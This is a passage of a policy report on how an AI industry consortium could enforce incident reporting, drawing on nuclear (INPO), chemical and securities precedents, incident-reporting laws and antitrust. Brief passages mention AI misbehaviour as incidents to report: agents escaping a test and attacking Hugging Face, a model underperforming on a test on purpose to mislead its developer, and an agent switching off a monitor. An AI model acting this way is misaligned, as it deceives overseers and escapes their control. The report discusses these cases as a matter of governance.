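Lenox thinks Responsible Care would probably have collapsed if Dow or DuPont had left. Pressure can also drive firms out before anyone expels them. In 1996 the association began giving a board committee the names of members making slow progress, and some of those firms reportedly resigned. An AI developer that resigned might have another body to join, especially if SAFE and the planned Standards Authority both open.

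A suspension is easier to carry out than an expulsion because the other members lose the firm's reports only temporarily. It can also be a severe penalty, since in the payoff model a member loses 9.4 from a year's suspension and 16 from permanent expulsion. The gap is this small because a firm cares less about benefits that are years away. The consortium could also require the suspended firm to keep filing reports as a condition of its return, so that the other members lose nothing.

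Fixing the penalty in advance would also help. If the rules prescribe a six-month suspension for a false quarterly statement, members won't have to vote on whether to punish their most valuable contributor, though they will still have to resist changing the rule when that contributor breaks it.

### Late reports and blame

Heavy penalties can discourage firms from coming forward. In August 2026, Anthropic found a January break-in that its first search had missed. If a consortium penalized late reporting as heavily as concealment, a member that made a similar discovery would have no reason to report it, since it might avoid the penalty by staying silent.

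The payoff model gives a rough idea of how lenient the consortium would have to be. If the consortium has a 50% chance of uncovering the old incident and expels firms that conceal one, silence lowers the member's payoff by 8 on average. Reporting lowers it by 6 even without a penalty for lateness, so the member will confess only if that penalty is less than 2.

If the consortium forgave late reports completely, members could hide embarrassing incidents until a journalist asked about them, and then report them without penalty. A sensible compromise would be a small penalty that grows each week after the firm discovers the incident, and the full penalty if somebody else raises it first. The consortium would need to check the discovery date against internal messages or alarm records, because a firm that had known about an incident for months could claim to have just found it.

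#### The argument for blame-free reporting

Supporters of blame-free reporting argue that organisations should not punish people for the errors they report. Many incidents begin with ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a test machine connected to the internet. The threat of punishment does little to prevent unintentional mistakes, but it gives the people who know most about them a reason to keep quiet.

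Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared hospital nursing units and found more recorded drug errors in the better-led ones, probably because nurses there were more willing to admit errors. Punishing units for high error counts would have meant punishing some of the best. A consortium that penalised members for having many incidents could likewise punish some of its best members.

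The main objection is that concealment is a choice. An engineer may leave a connection open by accident, but an executive who reads the incident report and orders staff not to file it does so deliberately. The psychologist James Reason argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) for a "just culture", in which people can report honest errors safely but know that some conduct remains unacceptable. The aviation authorities' limited immunity for pilots likewise covers only inadvertent violations.

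A consortium can accept both arguments by penalising every member that knowingly hides an incident, but never for the incident itself. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, similarly treats how to enforce reporting and how to respond to reports as separate design choices.

Some conduct falls between error and concealment. A developer might switch off its monitoring so that it has nothing to report, or suffer the same escape five times because it never made the repair other members recommended. Blame-free treatment would reward the first developer for not monitoring and give the second no reason to make the repair. The consortium could set separate duties to monitor and to repair, and penalise breaches of them while still accepting incident reports without blame.

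### What the existing bodies have published

SAFE leans heavily towards the blame-free approach, and the Linux Foundation's announcement mentions no penalty for a member that misses a deadline or files nothing. The announcement does propose that SAFE recommend improvements whose adoption others could verify, so they could at least see when a member had failed to act on a lesson.

Neither the Frontier Model Forum's announcement of its voluntary exchange nor its February 2026 update mentions penalties, and its membership page does not cover suspension, removal or appeal. The Forum says it has legal and technical arrangements for keeping exchanges confidential, but it has not published the consequences for a member that breaches them.

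The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may be stricter if it closely follows its reported model, FINRA, which can fine stockbrokers and bar them from the industry. But FINRA has the backing of federal law, which an ordinary consortium lacks.

### A fair procedure

Members that judge one another may be too harsh as well as too lenient, since a penalty can weaken a competitor. King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" may need to administer penalties, so that firms can't use them for strategic advantage. Mistakes would also weaken the incentive to report, because honesty would no longer protect a member from expulsion. If each honest member in the payoff model had a 5% chance of wrongful expulsion in every round, the consortium would have to catch 50% of withheld reports instead of 37.5%.

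A fair procedure starts with written notice that identifies the event, the rule and the evidence. This can be difficult when the evidence comes from an employee of the accused firm and the consortium has promised to keep that employee's name secret. The consortium could use the tip to decide where to send an auditor, and base the charge on what the auditor finds in the logs. If the auditor finds nothing, the consortium should probably do no more than question the firm privately, even though some guilty firms will escape punishment.

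The firm then needs a hearing at which it can explain itself and challenge the evidence. It may have judged in good faith that the event fell below the reporting threshold, or a government may have ordered it to keep silent. A suspected leak, unlike most suspected failures to report, needs quick action, so the consortium should be able to cut off the firm's access to sensitive reports immediately, provided that it holds the hearing within, say, two weeks.

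An independent panel should decide whether to expel or otherwise penalize a member. It might consist of a retired judge, an engineer with experience of AI systems and someone who has investigated accidents in another industry. None of them should work for a member or be seeking to. The panel would need authority to impose the penalty itself, because if it could only recommend one, the board would still have to decide whether to punish the consortium's largest contributor.

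An appeal should go to people who took no part in the first decision. They could check whether the panel followed the rules, considered the evidence and imposed a penalty similar to those in earlier cases. A short anonymised record of each decision would help them and show members how the panel interprets the rules. Members also need a way to change a rule that works badly. Andrew King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists impartial evaluation and forums for negotiating new rules among the features of more effective programmes.

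Finally, the decision should state what the firm must do to return. A firm that withheld reports might have to file them, let an auditor search for others and replace the executive who signed the false statement. A firm that sold a rival's secrets might have to wait years, and the rival should have a say in its return. The chemical distributors gave members that failed an audit a year to correct the problems and made them pay for a second audit. According to Nash, all the companies they suspended in 1992 for missing the deadline later met the requirements and rejoined.

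## Insurers and regulators behind private rules

*Outside enforcement* is pressure from a regulator, insurer or customer that pushes members to follow a private body's rules. Pressure from suppliers may have done this for the chemical distributors' association. Outside enforcement matters most for large members, because expelling them would seriously harm the consortium.

If an expelled member in the payoff model lost insurance or contracts worth 14, on top of the 16 it already loses, the consortium would have to catch only 20% of withheld reports instead of 37.5%.

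Competent private inspectors have worked in the American nuclear industry for decades without legal authority, but with a great deal of outside help. Supporters of self-regulation often cite the industry as an example.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every organisation licensed to run an American nuclear power plant has belonged to INPO since.

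The utilities' motive was largely fear of one another's mistakes. Walter McCarthy, chief executive of Detroit Edison, told his fellow executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, take the remark from Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). They point out that the country could generate its electricity in other ways, so another accident might have closed every nuclear plant. The utilities also shared a financial risk, under an arrangement that the blogger Devanney calls a "suicide pact". The Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to contribute if one accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers.

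INPO collects reports of faults and accidents, selects those that could recur elsewhere, and warns the other plants. In 1990, for example, it told them about problems with a type of relief valve, including badly set nozzles that could disable a safety system.

INPO also inspects the plants. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described the inspections in its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). INPO visited each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20 people, two thirds of them on loan from the industry. The team spent two weeks on site and several more preparing and writing up its findings. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

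Once a year, INPO's president showed all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a closed room. A chief executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. Taylor and Wolak report that one chief executive called this "management by embarrassment".

INPO keeps its full inspection reports more private than its grades. It at first sent the reports to the whole industry, but Rees noticed that they were worded tactfully because chief executives worried about the risks of candid reports. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, INPO's chief executive, said that discussions became more open. An AI consortium could similarly give an auditor's full report to the member concerned and only a grade to the others, while still circulating the lessons from incidents.

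This work is expensive. In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, roughly 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. INPO matched the industry's salaries so that its inspectors would know as much as the people they inspected.

### The insurer behind INPO

INPO's grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers, covers damage to nuclear plants and the losses when they can't produce power. NEIL requires a plant's owner to be an active member of INPO, or else to tell NEIL promptly and show that it has arranged equivalent oversight. No owner had tried the alternative by the time of the oil spill commission's account.

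NEIL charges less for plants with good grades. Its staff may read the grades at INPO's office but may not take copies. The utilities would find it hard to insure elsewhere. According to the ratings agency AM Best, NEIL "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage in the United States" (Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024)).

### Peach Bottom

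INPO's best-known test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant operated by Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining, and a year later they gave it a 5, on a scale where higher numbers are worse. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the utility's chief executive and met the company's leaders privately. In late 1986 the grade improved to 4.

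On March 31, 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. In its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the NRC also blamed managers for failing to identify and correct the problem. General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to make the control room more professional, had told the utility's managers without success before they tipped off the NRC.

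Pate described these events in a letter to the utility's board on January 11, 1988, which the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). After the shutdown, INPO had formed a panel of five industry advisers at the utility's request, but the utility sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting them. In December it refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation, then relented after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. INPO's representative found about seven inches of records, including an account of a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

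Pate called the situation an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and asked the chief executive to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues. Five days later Austin resigned, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019). The company's new managers carried out INPO's reforms.

*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's own chronology attributes it to the reports of sleeping operators. INPO had given the plant its lowest grade more than a year earlier, and the utility had kept it running. The NRC's criticism had not worked either. But once the plant was shut, the utility needed the NRC's permission to restart it, so its executives could no longer safely ignore INPO's low opinion of them. In September 1987 the NRC's chairman publicly rebuked them and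 said the plant would not restart soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

INPO had diagnosed the problem correctly, but its diagnosis had little effect until the contractors supplied evidence and the regulator shut down the plant. An AI consortium would probably also need competent auditors, a protected way for staff to report problems, and somebody with the power to make a developer stop.

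### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

American nuclear plants performed much better after 1979. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a typical reactor produced 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% in 2010. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

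INPO probably contributed, but it is hard to tell how much. Taylor and Wolak also credit changes at the NRC, mergers that put plants under more experienced operators, and prices that rewarded reliability. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers can't make the comparison between members and non-members that King and Lenox made for chemical companies. INPO has a far better reputation than early Responsible Care, but researchers haven't been able to test its effect as directly.

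The system also had a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers in 2002 found extensive corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, calls the corrosion the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had allowed the plant to delay a shutdown for crack inspections, and INPO's own inspections had not prevented the damage.

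The danger that one accident posed to every operator explains why the utilities founded INPO and why most of them wanted it to be strict. When some members challenged INPO during its first five years, senior executives conducted a review and gave it more authority, according to slides from the think tank CSIS. But Philadelphia Electric faced the same danger and still ignored the warnings, so the danger cannot fully account for INPO's success, although many people credit it. The other utilities had a reason to discipline Philadelphia Electric because they shared the danger, and the regulator and the insurer gave them the means to do so.

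#### What the public lost

Private inspection can also lead a regulator to do less. In 1982 the NRC cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was carrying out similar ones. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was still substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the plants. Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's warnings are confidential, so the public heard less. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices anyway.

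The NRC handled INPO's inspection reports more carefully. Its inspectors had to read the reports and check that the utility had told the NRC about every significant safety issue, but they could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. An AI regulator could adopt this arrangement. It would see what a consortium's auditors had found, and members would have less reason to fear that speaking frankly to those auditors would lead to a fine.

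### Why AI developers are harder to police

In the 1980s a utility was usually the only seller of electricity in its region, so it lost no sales by helping another utility run a safer plant. Regulators also set its prices, which limited what it could gain by taking risks. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one that skips some tests and releases its model first might gain a great deal.

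Nuclear plants also stayed in one place and used a small number of known designs, so an inspector on loan from another utility could recognise a fault and take home a better way of working. If OpenAI lent an inspector to Google, that person might bring back Google's trade secrets. A two-year inspection cycle would also be far too slow for companies that release several new models a year. An AI body would need more permanent staff and much more frequent inspections.

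It is also less clear that one AI accident would threaten every developer. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with finance, where firms had less incentive to restrain one another because governments considered the sector essential to the economy. AI may come to resemble finance. If hospitals, banks and government agencies depend on it more, governments will find it harder to shut the industry down after an accident, and each developer will have less to fear from a careless rival.

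### FINRA's force comes from the law

FINRA oversees stockbrokers, which do compete for customers. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a firm that trades securities for the public generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and join FINRA. An AI developer could keep operating after leaving a voluntary consortium, but a broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep trading for the public.

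The SEC supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to FINRA's rules. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which may reduce or cancel the penalty, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also penalise FINRA for failing to enforce its rules.

The SEC's review of FINRA's decisions helps protect brokers from a body that their competitors help to govern. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A body that can put a company out of business needs far more supervision than one that can only stop sending the company reports. If membership of an AI consortium became compulsory, an internal appeal panel would probably not be enough.

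### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a standards body modeled on FINRA, but so far no law backs it. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026, that the three were working on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They had originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李's (2026) *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the White House drafted an order for a joint public and private body, but the plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

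According to the same account, the Standards Authority would:

- support outside tests of models before their release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments;
- certify independent auditors.

The planners had not decided who could join or whether the Authority would test models itself. Such testing might duplicate work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They did not expect to include Meta and many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, but those firms might come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, but the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list.

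Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers remain undefined. It is also unclear whether developers would send their incident reports to the Authority, to one another or to a government. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Authority had opened.

#### Objections to the plan

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg was also critical, according to Stan. Some people in the industry fear that the Authority will become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum objected that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new body without solving the problem.

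The oil spill commission describes two American cases that support this last objection. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies adopted a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the federal environmental regulator held back from making rules. In 2008 a dam failed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of ash. In both cases the voluntary scheme replaced government oversight, whereas INPO worked alongside it.

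There is still a reasonable case for starting without a law. INPO did, and standards that engineers have already tried would be useful to a legislature later. The founders could make the Authority more credible by keeping it out of politics. INPO is not allowed to lobby for nuclear power, and the oil spill commission thought the American Petroleum Institute unfit to police oil companies because it had long lobbied against stricter safety rules.

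### Laws that require incident reports

Some governments already require developers to report serious incidents to them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. The table lists the main rules in California, New York and the European Union.

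| Law | Developers it covers | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10^26 computing operations | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours |
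| The EU's AI Act | Those whose models pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Deaths and other serious harm to health, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for developers that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

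A firm that must report an incident to a government has less to lose by also reporting it to a consortium. Suppose half of the loss of 6 in the payoff model comes from the risk that the authorities will find out. If the law already requires the firm to tell them, the firm loses only 3 by reporting to the consortium, and the share of withheld reports that the consortium has to catch falls from 37.5% to about 11%.

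The laws would also make it easy to write a rule requiring members to send the consortium a copy of every incident report they file with a government, with trade secrets removed if necessary. Members could authorise the government to confirm how many reports they had filed, so that the consortium could check compliance without seeing the government's files.

But the legal thresholds are high. California's law would cover an agent's escape if it killed or injured someone, and officials said the Hugging Face breakout did not qualify. Most near misses fall even further below the threshold, so developers can keep them from the government and have as much reason as before to keep them from rivals.

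The law might discourage a developer from telling the consortium about an incident close to the reporting threshold. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a message to other members would be evidence of when the developer knew. A cautious lawyer might delay that message until the developer had decided whether the law applied, which could take most of the 15 days. Legislators could reduce this problem by stating that an early warning to a consortium is not an admission that the incident was reportable.

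*Trust but Verify* argues that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If the state lowered its threshold, a consortium could more easily get reports of the same events, but firms might hesitate to describe smaller ones.

### Making membership a condition

Insurers, customers and governments could strengthen a consortium by requiring developers to join it. The oil spill commission similarly suggested that the government could make membership of a safety institute a condition of access to federal offshore oil and gas. Membership alone would prove little, so the condition should be that a developer files its reports, accepts audits and serves any penalty.

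#### Insurance

An insurer has an interest in preventing accidents, and it can charge careful firms less without waiting for a legislature. But NEIL is unusual because the utilities own it and can buy this insurance almost nowhere else. If one of several competing AI insurers required consortium membership, a developer could buy from another. The largest developers might prefer to bear their own losses.

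Insurers could also discourage reporting if they raised a member's premium each time it reported an incident. Suppose that in the payoff model each report cost another 2 in premiums, and expulsion still lost the member insurance worth 14. The consortium would then have to catch about 36% of withheld reports, almost as many as without an insurer. NEIL looks at the grades INPO's inspectors give a plant, not at how many faults the plant voluntarily reports. An AI insurer should likewise reward members for passing audits and ignore their incident reports when setting premiums.

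#### Contracts

Large customers could refuse to buy AI services from developers outside the consortium. Governments might do this through their purchasing rules, and banks or hospitals through their contracts. A firm willing to ignore its rivals' opinion might find it harder to ignore the loss of a large public contract. The buyer would only need to know whether the developer was in good standing, and would not need to see any confidential reports.

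This would give existing members a great deal of power over newcomers. If the Frontier Model Forum's current criteria decided who could sell to a government, a small developer might lose the contract because it could not afford the membership fee. NEIL's rule usefully allows an owner outside INPO to show that it has equivalent oversight. A purchasing rule could accept membership of any body that met a public standard, or reports made directly to a regulator. The rule would also need an independent appeals process.

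Buyers may not carry out a threat to stop buying from a suspended developer. A hospital that has built its records system around one developer's model can't replace it quickly, and a government may depend on the few companies it would have to punish. Buyers could make the threat more credible by applying it only to new contracts, so that a suspended developer would lose future business while existing services continued.

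#### Legal protection

A legislature could offer members a *safe harbour*, a legal promise that reports made under set conditions will not be used against the firms that file them. This would reduce the legal risk of reporting rather than increase the penalty for not reporting. It would appeal most to firms worried about lawsuits, including those with the most incidents to report.

The main argument against limiting this protection to members is that outsiders may have equally important things to report. An independent researcher or small developer who warned others about a dangerous flaw would have less protection than Google. Victims could also suffer if a company joined mainly to keep evidence from them. It would make more sense to protect any honest, timely report to an approved body, whether or not the reporter is a member, and to leave the underlying logs available to the courts.

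## Competition law and legal protection for sharing

A consortium creates three legal risks. A plaintiff or regulator may use an incident report against the developer that wrote it, and members may break competition law either by telling rivals commercially sensitive facts or by shutting a rival out of something it needs in order to compete. A safe harbour would deal with only the first risk. Reducing one risk can also increase another. A small, closed group leaks less but is more likely to face a complaint from a firm it turned away.

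In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, so even a weak claim worries corporate lawyers.

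### Shutting out a rival

The Supreme Court has decided three cases that bear closely on a consortium's membership rules. The first concerned the Associated Press, a news agency jointly owned by more than 1,200 newspapers. Its by-laws barred members from selling news to outsiders. A newspaper could join easily if it competed with no member. Otherwise, it needed either the competing member's consent or both a majority vote and a payment of 10% of everything the agency had collected from the applicant's local competitors since 1900.

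In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the Associated Press's membership rules broke the law because its members had combined to protect themselves from competition. The rules were illegal even though other news agencies existed and a newspaper could survive without the Associated Press. It could keep other restrictions on admission, as long as members did not consider whether an applicant competed with them.

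In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut the private telephone lines they used to trade with Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member, and refused to tell him why. Federal law required the Exchange to regulate its members, which might have justified the order. But in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this duty did not justify acting without giving Silver notice, an explanation or a chance to reply, and that the Exchange had therefore taken part in an illegal boycott.

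*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) limited that ruling. About 100 office-supply shops ran a cooperative that bought goods in bulk and shared the savings. It expelled one of them, Pacific, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits. A lower court ruled the expulsion automatically illegal because there had been no hearing, and the Supreme Court reversed. It held that courts should apply the rule of reason, rather than presume harm to competition, unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something its competitors needed.

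A consortium that refuses to admit a capable AI developer has a good defense under all three cases if it can show that the firm's security is poor. If the members voted knowing that the firm was taking their customers, and gave no reason unrelated to competition, the refusal would look much like the Associated Press's by-laws. A consortium can reduce this risk by publishing admission criteria that don't consider competition with members, and by having people who don't work for any member apply them.

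A developer expelled without a hearing would probably cite *Silver*. That argument has been weaker since 1985, because the Exchange's duty to act fairly came from its role under federal law, and an ordinary consortium has no such role. The argument would be much stronger against a body that a statute had put in charge of the industry. Even a private consortium would be unwise to skip the hearing, since a written record of the evidence is the best proof that it expelled the firm for leaking reports rather than for competing.

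The legal risk of excluding a developer depends mostly on whether it can compete without the consortium. SpaceXAI and several Chinese laboratories sell advanced models without access to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, which suggests that the exchange is useful but not yet essential. That could change if insurers or government buyers began to require membership, because an excluded developer would then lose customers as well as some warnings. Such requirements would make expulsion more effective as a penalty, but they would also make a wrongful expulsion more likely to be illegal. A consortium would reduce its legal risk by sending urgent warnings to outsiders and accepting that expelled firms can join a competing body.

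### Facts that rivals should not exchange

Competition authorities worry about information exchange because rivals that know one another's plans can stop competing without making a formal agreement. If two developers each learn that the other will release nothing before March, both face less pressure to release quickly.

In 2014, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that properly designed sharing of threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, mainly because the data are so technical. The digital fingerprint of a malicious file, for example, lets a competitor block the file but reveals nothing about prices, output or business plans. The agencies would still apply the rule of reason, considering the purpose of the exchange, the nature of the information and the likely effect on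 competition.

The only precedent came in 2000, when the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that serves the energy industry, that it did not intend to challenge an exchange of security practices and vulnerabilities. The institute had promised that participants would not discuss equipment prices or recommend a supplier, and the department also relied on a ban on discussing future product innovation. An AI consortium could easily accept the first two conditions, but the third is awkward because a report that an unreleased model escaped from a test is partly about a future product.

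Incident reports can reveal several things that developers normally keep from competitors. The entries below are invented examples.

| Detail in the report | What a rival could work out | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent escaped in final testing, three weeks before launch | The release date | The agent escaped in a test before release |
| How many agents were running, and on how many chips | Computing capacity | The number of escapes per thousand test runs |
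| What the lost computing time cost | The cost of serving customers, and so how far prices could fall | No figure |
| The customer affected and the terms of its contract | Customer lists and prices | The type of customer |
| The developer will hold the model back until June | Future output | A description of the repair, once it is finished |

Incident data could realistically reveal a company's computing capacity to competitors. About 1,200 agents escaped in the incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A competitor that knew how many chips each agent used could estimate from that number how much computing power OpenAI had set aside for the test.

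The last entry is the riskiest because a developer that tells its rivals it is delaying a release invites them to delay too, and if they do, a court might infer an agreement. Members can discuss which repairs work, but each should decide alone when to release its model.

Delay, aggregation and a neutral intermediary can make an exchange legally safer. The US agencies combined all three in a rule for surveys of health care prices and costs, which they withdrew in 2023. Under the rule, they would not normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic drew on at least five providers, none of which supplied more than 25% of the data. Six AI developers contributing equally would meet the last condition, at about 17% each. The statistic would fail if one of them ran 40% of all the agents, or if two refused to answer.

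A three-month delay would make an urgent warning useless. The consortium could instead split each report, immediately sending the traces an agent leaves in logs and holding back the scale and timing of the test until those details were out of date.

The intermediary should work for no member, receive the full report, and remove commercial details before passing it on. Using an intermediary does not make it legal to pass on facts that members could not legally tell one another directly. In a report on a 2026 antitrust conference, lawyers at the firm Axinn describe how claims against competitors that share data through a common service treat the service as a hub and the competitors as its spokes. Panelists at the conference thought US enforcers would treat an exchange as automatically illegal if the enforcers believed the evidence showed an intent to collude.

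#### Current guidance in the United States and Europe

American firms have less official guidance than they did a few years ago. The 2014 statement relied on general guidelines for collaboration among competitors that the agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. Officials now judge each arrangement case by case, as Keller and Heckman's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026) explains. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 and were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

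Even under the old guidelines, the largest developers could not have been sure of avoiding a challenge. In those guidelines, the DOJ and FTC promised not to challenge most collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would probably together exceed that share in any market for advanced models.

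A consortium can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, as the power institute did. The consortium would describe exactly what its members planned to exchange, and the department would state whether it currently intended to sue. The process suits a narrow exchange of incident reports. But the letter would not bind a court or prevent customers from suing.

European law is stricter in one respect. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors) treat some exchanges of sensitive information as infringements "by object", which means the Commission doesn't have to show that the exchange had any effect. Telling a competitor about future prices is the clearest example. For pooled data, the guidelines recommend that each company see only its own figures and the combined figures of the others, and that an independent manager handle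 the rest of the data.

The Commission also examines how a standards body treats outsiders. It is least likely to object if any competitor can take part, the procedure is transparent, and firms can use the resulting standard on fair terms. If the planned Standards Authority's three founders wrote the standards before deciding who else could join, the Authority would find these conditions harder to meet than SAFE would.

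### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress went further than the agencies. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies don't violate federal antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a security flaw or a method of defeating a safeguard. A defensive measure detects or blocks a threat. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026), the Act also overrides conflicting state law and protects the confidentiality of business information that companies give the government.

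The Act blocks lawsuits over sharing incident data, but not over the incident itself. If an agent damaged a hospital's computers, the developer could share the agent's traces with Google without being liable for sharing them, but the hospital could still sue over the damage.

The Act's exemption also does not permit boycotts or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans, according to the text on GovInfo. Members would still have to keep such details out of their reports, and an expelled developer could still bring an antitrust claim.

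#### Why a model's misbehaviour may fall outside it

The U.S. Code (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. An agent's break-in to another company's servers seems to fit this definition, even if no human intended it. A description of how the agent got in would be a fairly ordinary indicator.

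Other failures fit the definition badly. A model that deliberately does poorly on a test so that its developer will underestimate it has misled the developer but has not attacked a computer. If an agent turns off a monitor using permissions its developer gave it, a lawyer could argue that this harmed the system's security without authorisation, but another could reply that the agent had permission to change the settings. A finding that a model can help design a pathogen would fit even less well.

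Even when the Act covers an incident, it may not cover the most useful part of the report, which is the behaviour that the developer's training had rewarded. Rivals want to know this because their own training may reward the same behaviour. But this information explains how a product was made, so it may not qualify as an indicator or a defensive measure.

The Act may not protect companies that share information about distillation. Its definition of a threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the copying attempts as violations of the companies' terms of service. The exclusion may not apply to copiers who use stolen credentials or business accounts, but the companies can't be sure.

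Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance thinks one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but he would still like Congress to add new ones for things like distillation attacks, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

#### Whether it is still in force

As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force, but only until December 11. It was due to expire on September 30, 2025, and has since lapsed twice. Congress renewed it retroactively in February 2026 and extended it again in September in a temporary funding bill.

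Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked any long renewal that does not also restrict government contact with social media companies. The House has instead used its version of the annual defence bill, which would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that might combine government funding with the defence bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that senators were still negotiating the text.

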